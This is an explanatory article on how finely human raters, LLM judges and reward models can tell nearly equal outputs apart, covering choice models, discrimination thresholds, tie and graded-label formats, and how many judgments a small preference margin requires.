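# How Finely Reward Models and Human Raters Can Tell Similar Outputs Apart, and How Small Differences Add Up

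## What it means to be unable to tell two outputs apart

Developers train and evaluate language models largely by comparison. A person, or another model, reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, and thousands of these choices determine which behaviour training reinforces. The choices are easy to interpret when one output is clearly worse, but harder for a close pair, meaning two outputs that differ only slightly in quality. Suppose a model summarises a clinical trial twice, and the summaries are identical except that one ends "the drug reduces relapses" and the other ends "the drug probably reduces relapses". A rater reports no difference. She may have missed the extra word, or seen it and decided that it doesn't matter. Her preference may change from one day to the next. She may also be right that the two summaries are equally good.

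### Who compares, and where the comparisons go

Here, a "discriminator" is whoever or whatever compares the outputs. It may be a human rater, an LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare or grade outputs), or a reward model (a model that learns, usually from human comparisons, to give an output a numerical score).

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to build a reward model. Engineers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state into a single number, the score. They then train it on pairs of outputs that people have compared, adjusting it until the chosen output tends to score higher than the rejected one. The reward model then takes the place of people in scoring outputs from the language model being trained, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Some newer reward models write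 a critique or a rationale before they decide, which *RightDiff* (2026) contrasts with the conventional single score.

A human rater can call two answers equally good, but a reward model with a continuous score almost never gives two answers the same score. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model therefore puts all the answers to a prompt in a strict order. One of the paper's prompts is "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová won the women's doubles together, so either name is correct, yet the reward model Skywork V1 gave Hsieh −8.2 and Strýcová −1.7. The finer scores are not more accurate, either. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, scored −19.3, slightly below Jack Sock, a wrong answer, at −18.8.

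### Two models of a noisy choice

People who compare the same close pair twice do not always choose the same way, so theories of comparison predict probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each item a positive strength p. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the combined strength:

P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

An item with three times the strength of its rival therefore wins 75% of the time. If one writes each strength as e^u, where u is the item's utility, the same formula becomes the logistic function σ of the difference in utility:

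P(A over B) = σ(u_A − u_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every utility changes no probability. A score of −1.7 is therefore uninformative by itself, and only the reward gap Δ, the difference between two scores, matters. Reward models learn through this formula, since their training minimises −log σ(Δ) over pairs of chosen and rejected outputs. Read literally, the gap of 6.5 between the two doubles champions would mean that people prefer Strýcová's name in more than 99% of comparisons. That is hard to believe, and whether reward gaps match real choices (their calibration) is a separate empirical question.

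The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supposed that a specimen of handwriting, say, strikes the same observer as a little better on one occasion and a little worse on the next. The impressions form a normal distribution around the most common one, and he named their spread the "discriminal dispersion" of the specimen. The observer prefers A whenever the momentary impression of A lies above that of B. In the simplest version, Case V, all specimens have the same dispersion and their fluctuations are independent. Then

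S_A − S_B = √2 · z

where S is a specimen's position on the scale, in units of the dispersion, and z is the standard normal value for the proportion of choices that favour A. The √2 enters because the difference between two independent impressions has twice the variance of one.

After rescaling, the logistic and normal curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere, so the choice between them hardly matters for close pairs. The assumption of equal dispersions matters more. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone worked through three specimens, A, B and C, each 1.5 times as ambiguous as the one before. Judges would prefer B to A and C to B in 71% of comparisons each, although the two distances on the scale are unequal. The standard Bradley-Terry model also uses one noise level for all outputs. A pair of one-line factual answers and a pair of long poems could therefore produce the same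 split of votes without being equally far apart in quality.

### The curve and the 75% point

In psychology, the psychometric function shows how often a rater picks the better of two outputs, depending on how much they differ in utility. The rater makes a forced choice, meaning she can't declare a tie. The curve starts at 50%, the rate expected from guessing, rises as the difference grows, and levels off near 100%. It may level off a little lower because, as the textbook chapter *Basics* notes, people sometimes press the wrong button.

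The discrimination threshold is the difference at which the rate of correct choices reaches 75%, halfway between chance and perfect accuracy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, setting 1 / (1 + e^−d) equal to 3/4 gives e^−d = 1/3, so the threshold is d = ln 3, or about 1.10. The threshold is about 0.95 under Thurstone's Case V, where differences are in units of dispersion instead of log-odds.

Nothing special happens at this point on the curve. Thurstone, in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, described 0.75 as the customary choice of an arbitrary constant. Rouder and Mehrvarz (2026), in *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition*, mention both 0.75 and 0.707 as conventional targets, and other researchers use 80%. In Bradley-Terry units, the threshold is 0.88 with a criterion of 0.707 and 1.39 with a criterion of 0.80. Changing the criterion can therefore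 raise a rater's threshold by more than half even though her judgments stay the same.

People who feel they are guessing may still do considerably better than chance. In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), Peirce and Jastrow tested whether there is a threshold below which people can only guess. They pressed on a subject's fingertip with an adapted post-office scale and slightly raised then lowered the pressure, or the reverse, in an order decided by the colours of shuffled cards. The subject named the order and rated his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all". If a least perceptible difference existed, answers about anything smaller should have been wrong half the time. Peirce gave 706 answers with zero confidence, and only 270 of them, or 38%, were wrong. Jastrow, in a series with smaller weights, erred in 34% of his 1,560 zero-confidence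 answers. Each figure pools three sizes of weight, so neither is a single point on the curve.

Sanford and Halberda (2023), in *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law*, report a modern experiment that tested a smaller difference. People who briefly saw groups of 50 and 51 dots picked the larger group 51.3% of the time, an advantage over chance that only a large sample could reveal. Their survey found that both novices and psychology students expect people to do no better than chance when a difference is below some limit.

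Some researchers who study unconscious perception disagree about whether a stimulus can be so weak that people perform exactly at chance. *The Subliminal Threshold Estimation Procedure (STEP)* explains that, on a continuous curve, performance falls to chance only when the stimulus has no intensity at all. Other models, including one developed by Rouder and Mehrvarz, have a true floor, a range of weak stimuli at which people perform at chance. Data will not easily settle the matter, because an experiment of ordinary size cannot distinguish a tiny advantage from none. The continuous curve seems the safer assumption for text, if only because it keeps experimenters from treating every failure to tell two outputs apart as proof that they are equal.

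In the fingertip experiment, one pressure was in fact greater than the other. Thurstone observed that comparative judgments of value have no such objective standard, only proportions of similar judgments. The trial report may supply a standard for the two summaries, because the hedged version is better if the evidence was weak. When nothing outside the raters' choices determines which output is better, "the better output" can only mean the one that raters choose more often. The claim that raters beat chance on small differences is then partly true by definition, which is a good reason to test them on pairs where the answer has some independent support.

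### Sensitivity and bias

A rate of correct choices mixes two properties of the discriminator. Sensitivity is how strongly its choices respond to a real difference in quality. Bias is a lean that persists whatever the quality, for instance towards whichever output comes first. *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox*, a study of perceptual choices, separates the two with a curve that has this form when one applies it to a pair of outputs:

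P(choose the first output) = λ + (1 − 2λ) · σ(b + a·s)

Here, s is the quality of the first output minus that of the second, a is sensitivity (the slope of the curve), b is bias (a sideways shift), and λ is the rate of careless errors.

Suppose a rater makes no careless errors and judges a pair for which a·s is 0.5 when the better output comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. Without bias, she picks the better output 62% of the time in either order. With a bias of 0.5 towards the first position, she picks it 73% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. An experimenter who always put the better output first would place her close to the threshold, and one who always put it second would conclude that she was guessing, although her sensitivity is the same in both cases. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* describes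 the same inflation from bias in forced-choice detection tasks. Forcing a choice does not by itself remove bias, and *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* cites a series of studies that found several types of it under this design.

Swapping the order of the outputs balances out a position bias but not a preference for length, because the longer text is longer in either position. In the example, the hedged summary is one word longer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a slight preference for longer and more positively framed responses, both in human preference data and in the models that learned from it, although these factors alone could not explain the models' decisions. Whether such a preference is a bias depends on what the rater was asked to judge. A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more information.

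### Three senses of "indistinguishable"

Someone who calls two outputs indistinguishable may be making any of three claims, and they need very different evidence.

In the weakest sense, being unable to tell two outputs apart means that a single judgment cannot reliably separate them. This is true of many close pairs, because below the 75% threshold a single forced choice goes to the worse output more than one time in four. A hundred judgments might still separate them.

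A stronger claim is that some given number of judgments cannot separate them. Here the useful quantity is the preference margin δ, the share of judgments that favour one side minus one half. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a working rule for the number of independent judgments that detect a margin with 90% probability at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

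The constant matches the one from ordinary power analysis, (1.96 + 1.28)² / 4. Lee cautions that his theory supports the inverse square but not the precise constant. Under the inverse square, halving the margin quadruples the required sample size. The rates in the table come from the Bradley-Terry model, and the last column comes from Lee's rule.

| Utility difference | Rate of choosing the better output | Margin δ | Judgments needed |
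|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 0.012 | about 16,800 |
| 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.025 | about 4,200 |
| 0.25 | 56.2% | 0.062 | about 680 |
| 0.50 | 62.2% | 0.122 | about 175 |
| 1.10 (threshold) | 75.0% | 0.250 | about 42 |

In Lee's example, people compare two chatbots across many prompts. One chatbot wins 56% of the 50 judgments in a pilot. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 731 judgments, but such comparisons typically use no more than 500. Finding no difference with 500 judgments is therefore not evidence that the chatbots are equally good. The same arithmetic applies when many independent raters compare one pair of summaries.

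No finite number of votes can establish the strongest claim, that no comparison of any kind could separate the outputs. If 1,000 judgments split 500 to 500, the true rate could still be 47% or 53%. An even split may also hide two groups of raters, one that always prefers the hedged output and one that never does. Thurstone anticipated this problem when he extended his law from one observer to a group, on the condition that prejudice had not "split in some curious way" the people in it. Other procedures may also separate outputs that direct votes do not. A program that compares the texts letter by letter finds the word "probably" at once, and a rater with the trial report open may know whether the hedge belongs there. Two outputs that seem equal side by side may also fare differently against a third. Choice theorists model this pattern with semiorders, orderings in which a preference appears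 only when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold.

Viswanathan and colleagues assume that the answers to a prompt fall into a finite number of classes, each made up of equally good answers. They argue that this is realistic because there is a limit to how small a difference people can perceive. That claim about perception is hard to reconcile with Peirce and Jastrow's results, but Viswanathan and colleagues' Wimbledon example does not depend on it. The names "Hsieh Su-wei" and "Barbora Strýcová" are easy to tell apart, and they are equally good answers because the prompt asked for any winner.

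### Noticing a difference and knowing which output is better

The Wimbledon answers show that noticing a difference and ranking the outputs are separate tasks. *RightDiff* separates them in an automated judge, which first looks for differences between two outputs, then derives criteria from them, judges the outputs on each criterion and finally makes an overall decision. A discriminator can fail at any of these steps. A hurried reader of the two summaries may miss the word "probably", and a reader who notices it may not know how strong the trial's evidence was, and so may not be able to tell which summary is better.

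When judges compare two pieces of creative writing, nearly all the difficulty is in ranking them, because the pieces obviously differ. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that 14 language models, prompted as judges without examples, picked the piece people preferred only 53.9% of the time on average, while specialised reward models did so 58.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a low score on such pairs is not evidence that the judge failed to see a difference.

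Conversely, a rater can detect a difference without being aware of it. Sanford and Halberda distinguish a behavioural threshold, below which choices would fall to chance, from a threshold of consciousness, below which the observer would feel that she was only guessing. The two need not coincide. A rater may favour the hedged summary somewhat more often than not and still be unable to say what is different about it. She will say no if the experimenter asks whether the summaries differ, but if she has to choose between them, her choices over enough trials will show that they do.

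## How to ask people about outputs that are nearly equal

A rater can favour the better of two summaries without noticing any difference between them, so the format of the question affects how much of a small difference shows up in the data. Some formats also cost more than others.

Most of the arithmetic below uses one close pair, in which the first output's utility is 0.2 Bradley-Terry units higher than the second's. This gap is less than a fifth of the discrimination threshold of 1.10.

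### Forced choice

The Bradley-Terry model predicts that forced choices on this pair will split 55.0% to 45.0%. Each judgment takes little effort, since the rater only reads two outputs and picks one, but by Lee's rule it takes about 1,060 judgments to detect such a small lean reliably. Training datasets rarely have close to that many judgments per pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each output usually appears in only one comparison. A single forced choice on this pair goes to the worse output 45% of the time, and because the data don't record how close the decision was, it looks the same as a choice that every rater would have made.

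The split also doesn't show why raters differ. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each annotator's preferences never change. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each output and always prefers the output with the higher total. Across people, the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. On this account, a 55–45 split means that 55% of people prefer the first output every time. The same formula also fits people whose preferences change from day to day, so a developer has to ask the same raters twice to distinguish the two cases.

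### Letting raters declare a tie

Some pairs seem to call for a third answer, a tie. In one pair from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has more than 160,000 compared pairs, someone asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One reply is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, cite this pair because ten reward models gave it an average gap of only 0.0027. They also cite two answers about *Oliver Twist* with an average gap of zero. That example is less convincing because one answer lists themes from the book and the other rambles about poverty, so many readers would probably prefer one of them.

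The statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1967. If the outputs have utilities a and b, then

P(first preferred) = e^a / (e^a + θe^b)

P(second preferred) = e^b / (e^b + θe^a)

and the remaining probability goes to ties. The parameter θ is at least 1, and at exactly 1 there are no ties. Dividing the first line through by e^a turns it into σ(a − b − ln θ), which has a simple interpretation. The rater forms a noisy impression of the difference, and she declares a tie whenever that impression lies within ln θ of zero. With θ = 1.5, this band extends 0.41 to either side, and two exactly equal outputs tie 20% of the time. The example pair gets 44.9% of votes for the first output, 35.3% for the second and 19.8% ties.

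A tie therefore reflects both how close the decision was and how readily the rater declares ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu asked two language models whether the answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama 3 70B found 847 ties and Qwen2 72B found 3,553, more than four times as many. They used language models because human preference data with ties are scarce, so it is unclear how widely θ varies between people.

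Developers who collect ties often discard them because the standard training formula has no term for them. In the example, the remaining votes split 56.0% to 44.0%. A developer who fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to these votes will estimate a gap of 0.240, which is 20% too large, because the discarded judgments were those in which the difference seemed smallest. The developer also loses a fifth of the labels, which cost as much as the others.

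The opposite error occurs if there is no tie option and raters who see a tie choose at random. Each output then gets half of the 19.8%, so the votes split 54.8% to 45.2% and the estimated gap falls to 0.192. Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that random splitting always shrinks the gap, by at most ln((1 + θ²) / 2θ). This bound is 0.08 when θ is 1.5, but the reduction can be a large share of a small gap. With θ = 5, the value that worked best in their training experiments, a true gap of 0.2 would shrink to 0.11.

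The fingertip experiments of Peirce and Jastrow give some reason to doubt the assumption of random splitting. Their subjects were right more than 60% of the time when they reported no confidence at all. In the example with θ = 1.5, the forced votes return to 55.0% if raters who would have declared a tie favour the better output just 51% of the time. Random splitting may therefore be a fair approximation when ties are rare, but it is riskier when raters declare them often.

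Roger Davidson proposed a different model in 1970. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths, so that

P(first preferred) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + νe^((a+b)/2))

where ν sets how common ties are. In this model, the ratio of wins to losses is still e^(a−b), exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. Discarding ties therefore does not distort the gap, although it still wastes data. The table compares the two models for the example pair, with ν set so that equal outputs again tie 20% of the time.

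| | Rao-Kupper (θ = 1.5) | Davidson (ν = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First / second / tie | 44.9% / 35.3% / 19.8% | 44.0% / 36.0% / 19.9% |
| Estimated gap without the ties | 0.240 | 0.200 |
| Estimated gap after random splitting | 0.192 | 0.160 |

The models' predicted votes for this pair differ by less than a percentage point, so an experiment on it would need a very large sample to tell the models apart. A developer who drops ties and trusts the resulting gap is in effect assuming Davidson's model, probably without having tested it.

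Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that reward models don't need the Rao-Kupper model, because a reward model has to capture which outputs people prefer but need not predict how often they declare a tie. They count a tie as half a vote for each output, which requires no extra parameter. On average, this gives the same result as splitting ties at random, without the added noise. If the Rao-Kupper model is right, half votes therefore shrink the gap as much as random splitting does. Liu, Pan and colleagues avoid this conclusion by assuming that labels are unbiased, meaning that their average equals the share of the population that prefers the first output. The disagreement is about human behaviour, so researchers could test it by asking people who declare a tie which output they would choose if they had to.

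### Graded strength

Many annotation schemes also ask how much better the preferred output is. Meta's Llama 3 team used four levels: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better". According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, the team merged the top two levels for training and discarded the "slightly better" and "marginally better" pairs it had paid raters to grade.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that graded labels take raters more effort and that people have difficulty judging their own judgments. "Slightly better" may also mean different things to different people. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling raters that it means 75% of the population would prefer that output, which is also the discrimination threshold. The example pair, at 55%, is much closer to "same" (50%) than to "slightly better". Under their assumption, the average would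 be right if 80% of raters said "same" and 20% said "slightly better". Individual raters probably can't estimate population percentages this well. Liu, Pan and colleagues appeal to the wisdom of the crowd, citing a contest in which 787 guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. But raters may share a taste for longer answers, for instance, and averaging does not remove an error that everyone makes.

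Liu, Pan and colleagues tested how the number of rating levels affects accuracy by training small reward models on labels they simulated from a larger one. They used RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A model built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 76.7% with two labels, 80.2% when "same" was added, and 81.0% with five labels. One built on Gemma 2 2B scored 82.4%, 85.8% and 85.8%. Most of the gain came from the tie option. However, the simulated labels were unbiased by construction, so real raters might benefit less from a tie option, or might need the finer scale more.

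Training on graded labels requires some way to relate the words to reward gaps. Earlier methods used numbers that someone had picked by hand, such as a margin of 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the boundaries from the data instead. They place a series of cut-points ζ along the scale of reward gaps and assume that

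P(label at or below level k) = σ(ζ_k − Δ)

where Δ is the reward gap and ζ_k is the upper boundary of level k. The probability of any one label is the difference between the values at its two boundaries. Suppose the cut-points are at ±0.41 and ±2, and the gap is 0.2. Raters will then say "much better" 14.2% of the time, "slightly better" 30.7%, "same" 19.8%, "slightly worse" 25.3% and "much worse" 10.0%. The inner two cut-points by themselves give the Rao-Kupper model, with ln θ as the boundary of a tie.

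During training, the algorithm computes the reward gap for each pair and the probability of the rater's label. It then adjusts the reward model and the cut-points together to make that label more likely. If raters keep choosing "slightly better" for pairs whose gaps lie just above the boundary with "much better", the boundary moves up. The most successful version makes the cut-points symmetric, so that "slightly worse" mirrors "slightly better".

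If every reward gap in the training data falls between the right cut-points, a reward model can improve its fit indefinitely by scaling up all rewards and cut-points by the same factor. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on large cut-points. The learned position of "slightly better" therefore depends partly on the size of the penalty and should not be read as a measurement of human perception.

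On the test set of HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 to 3, the symmetric version predicted the exact label for 29.7% of pairs and came within one level for 72.5%. Reward models that Afsharrad and colleagues trained by older methods, with cut-points fitted afterwards, came within one level for at most 48.7%. The figure was about 85% on validation data from HelpSteer3, a related dataset. This measure is generous for close pairs, because "same" is within one level of both "slightly better" and "slightly worse", so a model could do well on it without identifying the better output. In ordinary accuracy, the symmetric version came first in seven of twelve combinations of language model, dataset and benchmark, and methods with hand-picked numbers came first in four of the others.

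Afsharrad and colleagues also moved every training label up or down by one level at random. Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed: it was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. This suggests that raters who confuse neighbouring grades do little harm. The result is less relevant to raters who prefer the worse output in a close pair, because moving one level turns "slightly better" into "same" or "better" but never into "slightly worse".

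### Separate ratings

Raters can also score each output alone, say from 1 to 5, and the developer can subtract one score from the other, but this format records small differences poorly. The two trial summaries from the previous section might both get a 4, and a rater who reads them an hour apart may never notice that only one contains the word "probably". If she gives one of them a 3, she may just have become stricter between readings. Liu, Pan and colleagues add that people find it hard to put an exact number on quality, and that avoiding this task was one of the original reasons for learning rewards from comparisons.

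But ratings show how good each output is, whereas a comparison shows only how the two differ, so it can give the same result for two excellent outputs as for two terrible ones. Ratings also require fewer judgments when there are many outputs, since ten outputs need ten ratings but form 45 pairs. The same person should rate both outputs in a pair, because differences in leniency between raters can easily exceed the difference being measured.

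### Response time

People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, so a slow choice may indicate a close pair. Recording the time requires no extra work from the rater. But a choice may also be slow because the texts were long, the rater took a break, or the rater is generally slower than others.

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, uses only the order of response times within groups where the times are likely to be comparable, such as the choices of one annotator. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking with its reward gaps. An artificial item with a gap of zero comes last, which pushes every preferred output to score above the rejected one. Suppose an annotator takes 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 seconds over another, and write Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the reward gaps in favour of her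 choices. The probability of the observed ranking is then

e^Δ₁ / (e^Δ₁ + e^Δ₂ + 1) × e^Δ₂ / (e^Δ₂ + 1)

Training increases this product, so it favours a larger gap for the faster choice. The last factor is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability, which is the only factor when a group contains just one comparison.

With simulated choices and response times, ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match a Bradley-Terry model trained on all of it. Results were worse when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, so the timing information helped.

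Real response times did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 crowdworkers and four annotations for each pair. They suspect that the times were uninformative because the workers also had to grade and justify their preferences. Ranking comparisons by how much the four annotators agreed raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry model. Ranking by stated strength, "slight" or "clear", raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The agreement result is the most useful of these for close pairs, but measuring agreement requires several people to judge each pair. ResponseRank also discards declared ties, although these are the most direct sign that a pair is close.

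### Which pairs to ask about

The accuracy of the labels also depends on which pairs raters see. Sun and colleagues consider two outputs from a language model for the same prompt, with utilities drawn from one normal distribution. A rater picks the better output with probability σ(β|d|), where d is the utility difference and β is the rater's ability. When the scaled difference βd has a variance of 1, raters label about 67.5% of such pairs correctly. This rises to about 72.5%, 77.8% and 84.3% for variances of 2, 4 and 10. Sun and colleagues give these percentages for the variance of the scaled utilities, but by their own formula the difference has twice that variance, so the percentages apply to the variance of the difference.

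Better raters and more varied outputs have the same effect in this model, since both increase the variance of βd. One way to get more variety is to compare outputs across prompts, for example an answer about running with an answer about buying a suit. This adds the variation in average quality between prompts to the variation within each prompt. If the two are equally large, the variance of the difference doubles, and label accuracy rises from 67.5% to 72.5% with the same raters. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric, single-peaked distributions, comparisons across prompts are on average at least as accurate as comparisons within a prompt.

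Experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest the same thing, although they used reward models as the annotators. In one test, they generated ten responses to each prompt and compared the two in the middle of the ranking. Reward models trained on these similar pairs often failed to help select better outputs, while those trained on comparisons across prompts did much better. Comparing across prompts made less difference when they paired the best response with the worst. Randomly drawn pairs had about the same average gap as the similar pairs, which suggests that close pairs are common in ordinary preference data.

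The simulated annotators could compare answers to unrelated questions as easily as answers to the same one, but people may not be able to. It is hard to say whether a good answer about running is better than a good answer about suits, and this difficulty could cancel the gain. Any gain comes from giving raters easier pairs and doesn't make them better at judging close ones. Easy pairs also contain little information about the size of a gap, because nearly everyone chooses the same output whether the gap is 5 or 10. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing outputs with fairly similar rewards when the aim is to recover the rewards themselves.

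### Choosing a format

Forced choice is best for measuring a discrimination threshold because a rater's readiness to declare ties cannot affect the result. The experimenter should choose close pairs and swap the order of the outputs. If a developer wants to know whether users would care about a change to a model, a tie option is more informative, because a high rate of ties suggests that they wouldn't.

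A study can have both if raters first choose one of the two outputs or a tie, and those who choose a tie then say which output they would pick if they had to. Liu, Ge and Zhu describe this procedure when they set up their theory. In the example, raters would face the second question in only a fifth of judgments, and their answers would show whether ties split at random.

Three labels seem a sensible default for training a reward model, if the training method uses the ties. Finer grades are worth collecting only if someone will use them. The MultiPref results suggest that adding a few raters per pair may be a better use of money than a more detailed scale, though this is one dataset and its scale had only two grades of strength. Separate ratings are the right choice when the developer needs to know whether either output is good enough to use. Response times are worth saving because they cost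 almost nothing to record, but a developer should check them against the agreement between raters before training on them.

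## How to measure the smallest difference human raters detect

To measure a rater's discrimination threshold, an experimenter needs pairs of outputs that differ by a known amount. Peirce and Jastrow could read that amount off a scale, but with text the experimenter has to create the difference or find someone to grade it. The experimenter then collects forced choices, repeats some of them, and fits a curve to the results.

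### Pairs with a known difference

The cleaner method is to create the difference, for example by adding one, two, four or eight small factual errors to copies of accurate clinical trial summaries. Raters see an original next to one of its copies, in random order, and must pick the better summary. The original is known to be better, so the experimenter can count correct choices. However, the resulting threshold applies only to factual errors. Raters who are good at spotting errors may still be poor at choosing the clearer of two accurate summaries.

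The alternative is to collect natural pairs and grade them independently. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, has such data. An automated judge scored each reconstruction, and people compared pairs of reconstructions, expressing 2,990 preferences. They agreed with the judge about half the time when the scores differed by less than two points, and 87.0% of the time when the scores differed by more than ten. The difference at which people would agree with the judge 75% of the time therefore lies somewhere in between.

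The even split below two points may mean that people can't judge such small differences. It may also mean that the judge's small margins are mostly noise, so that the higher score often goes to the worse reconstruction. Noise in the grades flattens the curve and makes the threshold look larger than it is. Averaging several graders' scores reduces this noise. The graders should also be different people from the raters, because someone who grades a pair and then compares it will tend to agree with their own grades.

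The threshold may also depend on how good the outputs are. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which people judged which of two charts showed the stronger correlation. They could detect smaller differences when both correlations were high. A similar effect seems likely for text, since one more error probably stands out more in an otherwise perfect summary than in one that already has ten. Separate thresholds for good and poor outputs are therefore worth estimating.

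### Fitting the curve

Suppose the trial-summary experiment yields 200 forced choices at each number of errors, with these invented results:

| Errors in the copy | Chose the original | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 57% |
| 2 | 66% | 64% |
| 4 | 75% | 76% |
| 8 | 92% | 91% |

The simplest curve assumes that every error adds the same amount a to the difference in utility, so the rate of correct choices for k errors is σ(a·k). The value of a that makes the observed choices most probable is 0.295. The rate reaches 75% when a·k equals ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so the threshold is 1.10 / 0.295, or about 3.7 errors (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 4.4). With only 50 choices at each level, the interval would run from 2.8 to 5.4, too wide to detect a modest difference between two groups of raters.

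Errors may not add up so evenly. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* uses a Weibull curve, whose usual form for forced choices is

P(correct) = 1 − ½ · e^(−(k/α)^β)

Here α stretches the curve along the axis and β changes its shape, so the second error can matter more or less than the first. The paper fits one curve for each participant at each base correlation and takes the difference at which the curve crosses 75% as the smallest that participant can detect.

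Separate curves are useful because raters differ. If half of them have a threshold of two errors and half a threshold of eight, a curve fitted to the pooled choices matches neither group. The intervals above assume that all 800 choices are independent, which is false if 20 people made 40 choices each. To correct for this with a bootstrap, the experimenter draws a new group of raters at random from the original group, allowing repeats, refits the curve, and does this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting thresholds is the interval to report. *ReFigBench* resamples its source tasks 5,000 times in this way and finds that people agreed with the judge 72.4% of the time overall, with an interval of 70.7% to 74.1%.

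### Repeating the judgments

Showing the same pair to the same rater twice reveals how noisy her choices are, even when nobody knows which output is better. If she picks one of the outputs with probability ½ + δ and her two choices are independent, they match with probability

(½ + δ)² + (½ − δ)² = ½ + 2δ²

At the discrimination threshold, δ is 0.25, so a rater's choices on repeated pairs match 62.5% of the time. She contradicts herself on the other 37.5%, which doesn't show that she is careless.

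A rater should see the repeated pair days later, so that she doesn't answer from memory, and with the two outputs in reverse order. A rater who always picks the output on the left would agree with herself every time if the order stayed the same, but never if it were reversed.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how often raters repeat their choices. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same answer as before 68.0% of the time.

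| First answer | Same side three days later | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 75% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 78% |

The intervals are already wide, and they treat the 75 comparisons as independent even though only ten people made them. The 15-point gap between "slightly" and "much" could easily be chance. A participant who switched to "about the same" on the second occasion also counts as inconsistent, so the rate expected from guessing is not exactly 50%.

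The most surprising result is that people who called one answer much better than the other preferred it again only 73.9% of the time, even though a language model had screened 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences. Because the "slightly better" judgments had low consistency, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on the "much better" ones. That is reasonable for a benchmark but leaves the models untested on the pairs that matter for measuring a threshold.

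An experimenter can also check how strongly raters say they prefer an output against other people's judgments. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) withholds one annotator's judgment in HelpSteer3 and tests whether the other annotators are more likely to agree with it when their preferences are stronger. This test doesn't require asking the same raters again, but it can't replace doing so, because two people may disagree even when each is perfectly consistent.

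People seem more consistent when they judge how similar two outputs are than when they rank them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. No rating changed by more than one point. Different annotators' ratings of overall similarity were within one point of each other 78.1% of the time. One point is a generous tolerance on a five-point scale, but the results fit the idea that people can perceive a difference consistently even when their preferences are inconsistent.

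The same study included pairs of identical responses to check that annotators recognised them. In a preference experiment, a tendency to choose the first of two identical outputs is position bias. If raters may declare ties, the share of identical pairs they call equal shows how readily they do so.

### How many judgments a small margin takes

Lee's rule for detecting a preference margin δ, n ≈ 2.63/δ², follows from the way a share of votes varies by chance. If raters have no preference, the share of n judgments that favour the first output has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n) around one half. A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the result significant when the share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from one half. If the true margin is δ, the share varies around ½ + δ by nearly the same amount. It will pass the cutoff 90% of the time if ½ + δ lies a further 1.28 standard deviations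 beyond it. So

δ = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n)

and solving for n gives 3.24² / (4δ²), or 2.63/δ².

In Lee's example of two chatbots, where δ is 0.06 and n is about 731, the standard deviation is 1.85 percentage points and the cutoff is 53.6%. The true rate of 56% is 1.28 standard deviations above the cutoff, as required.

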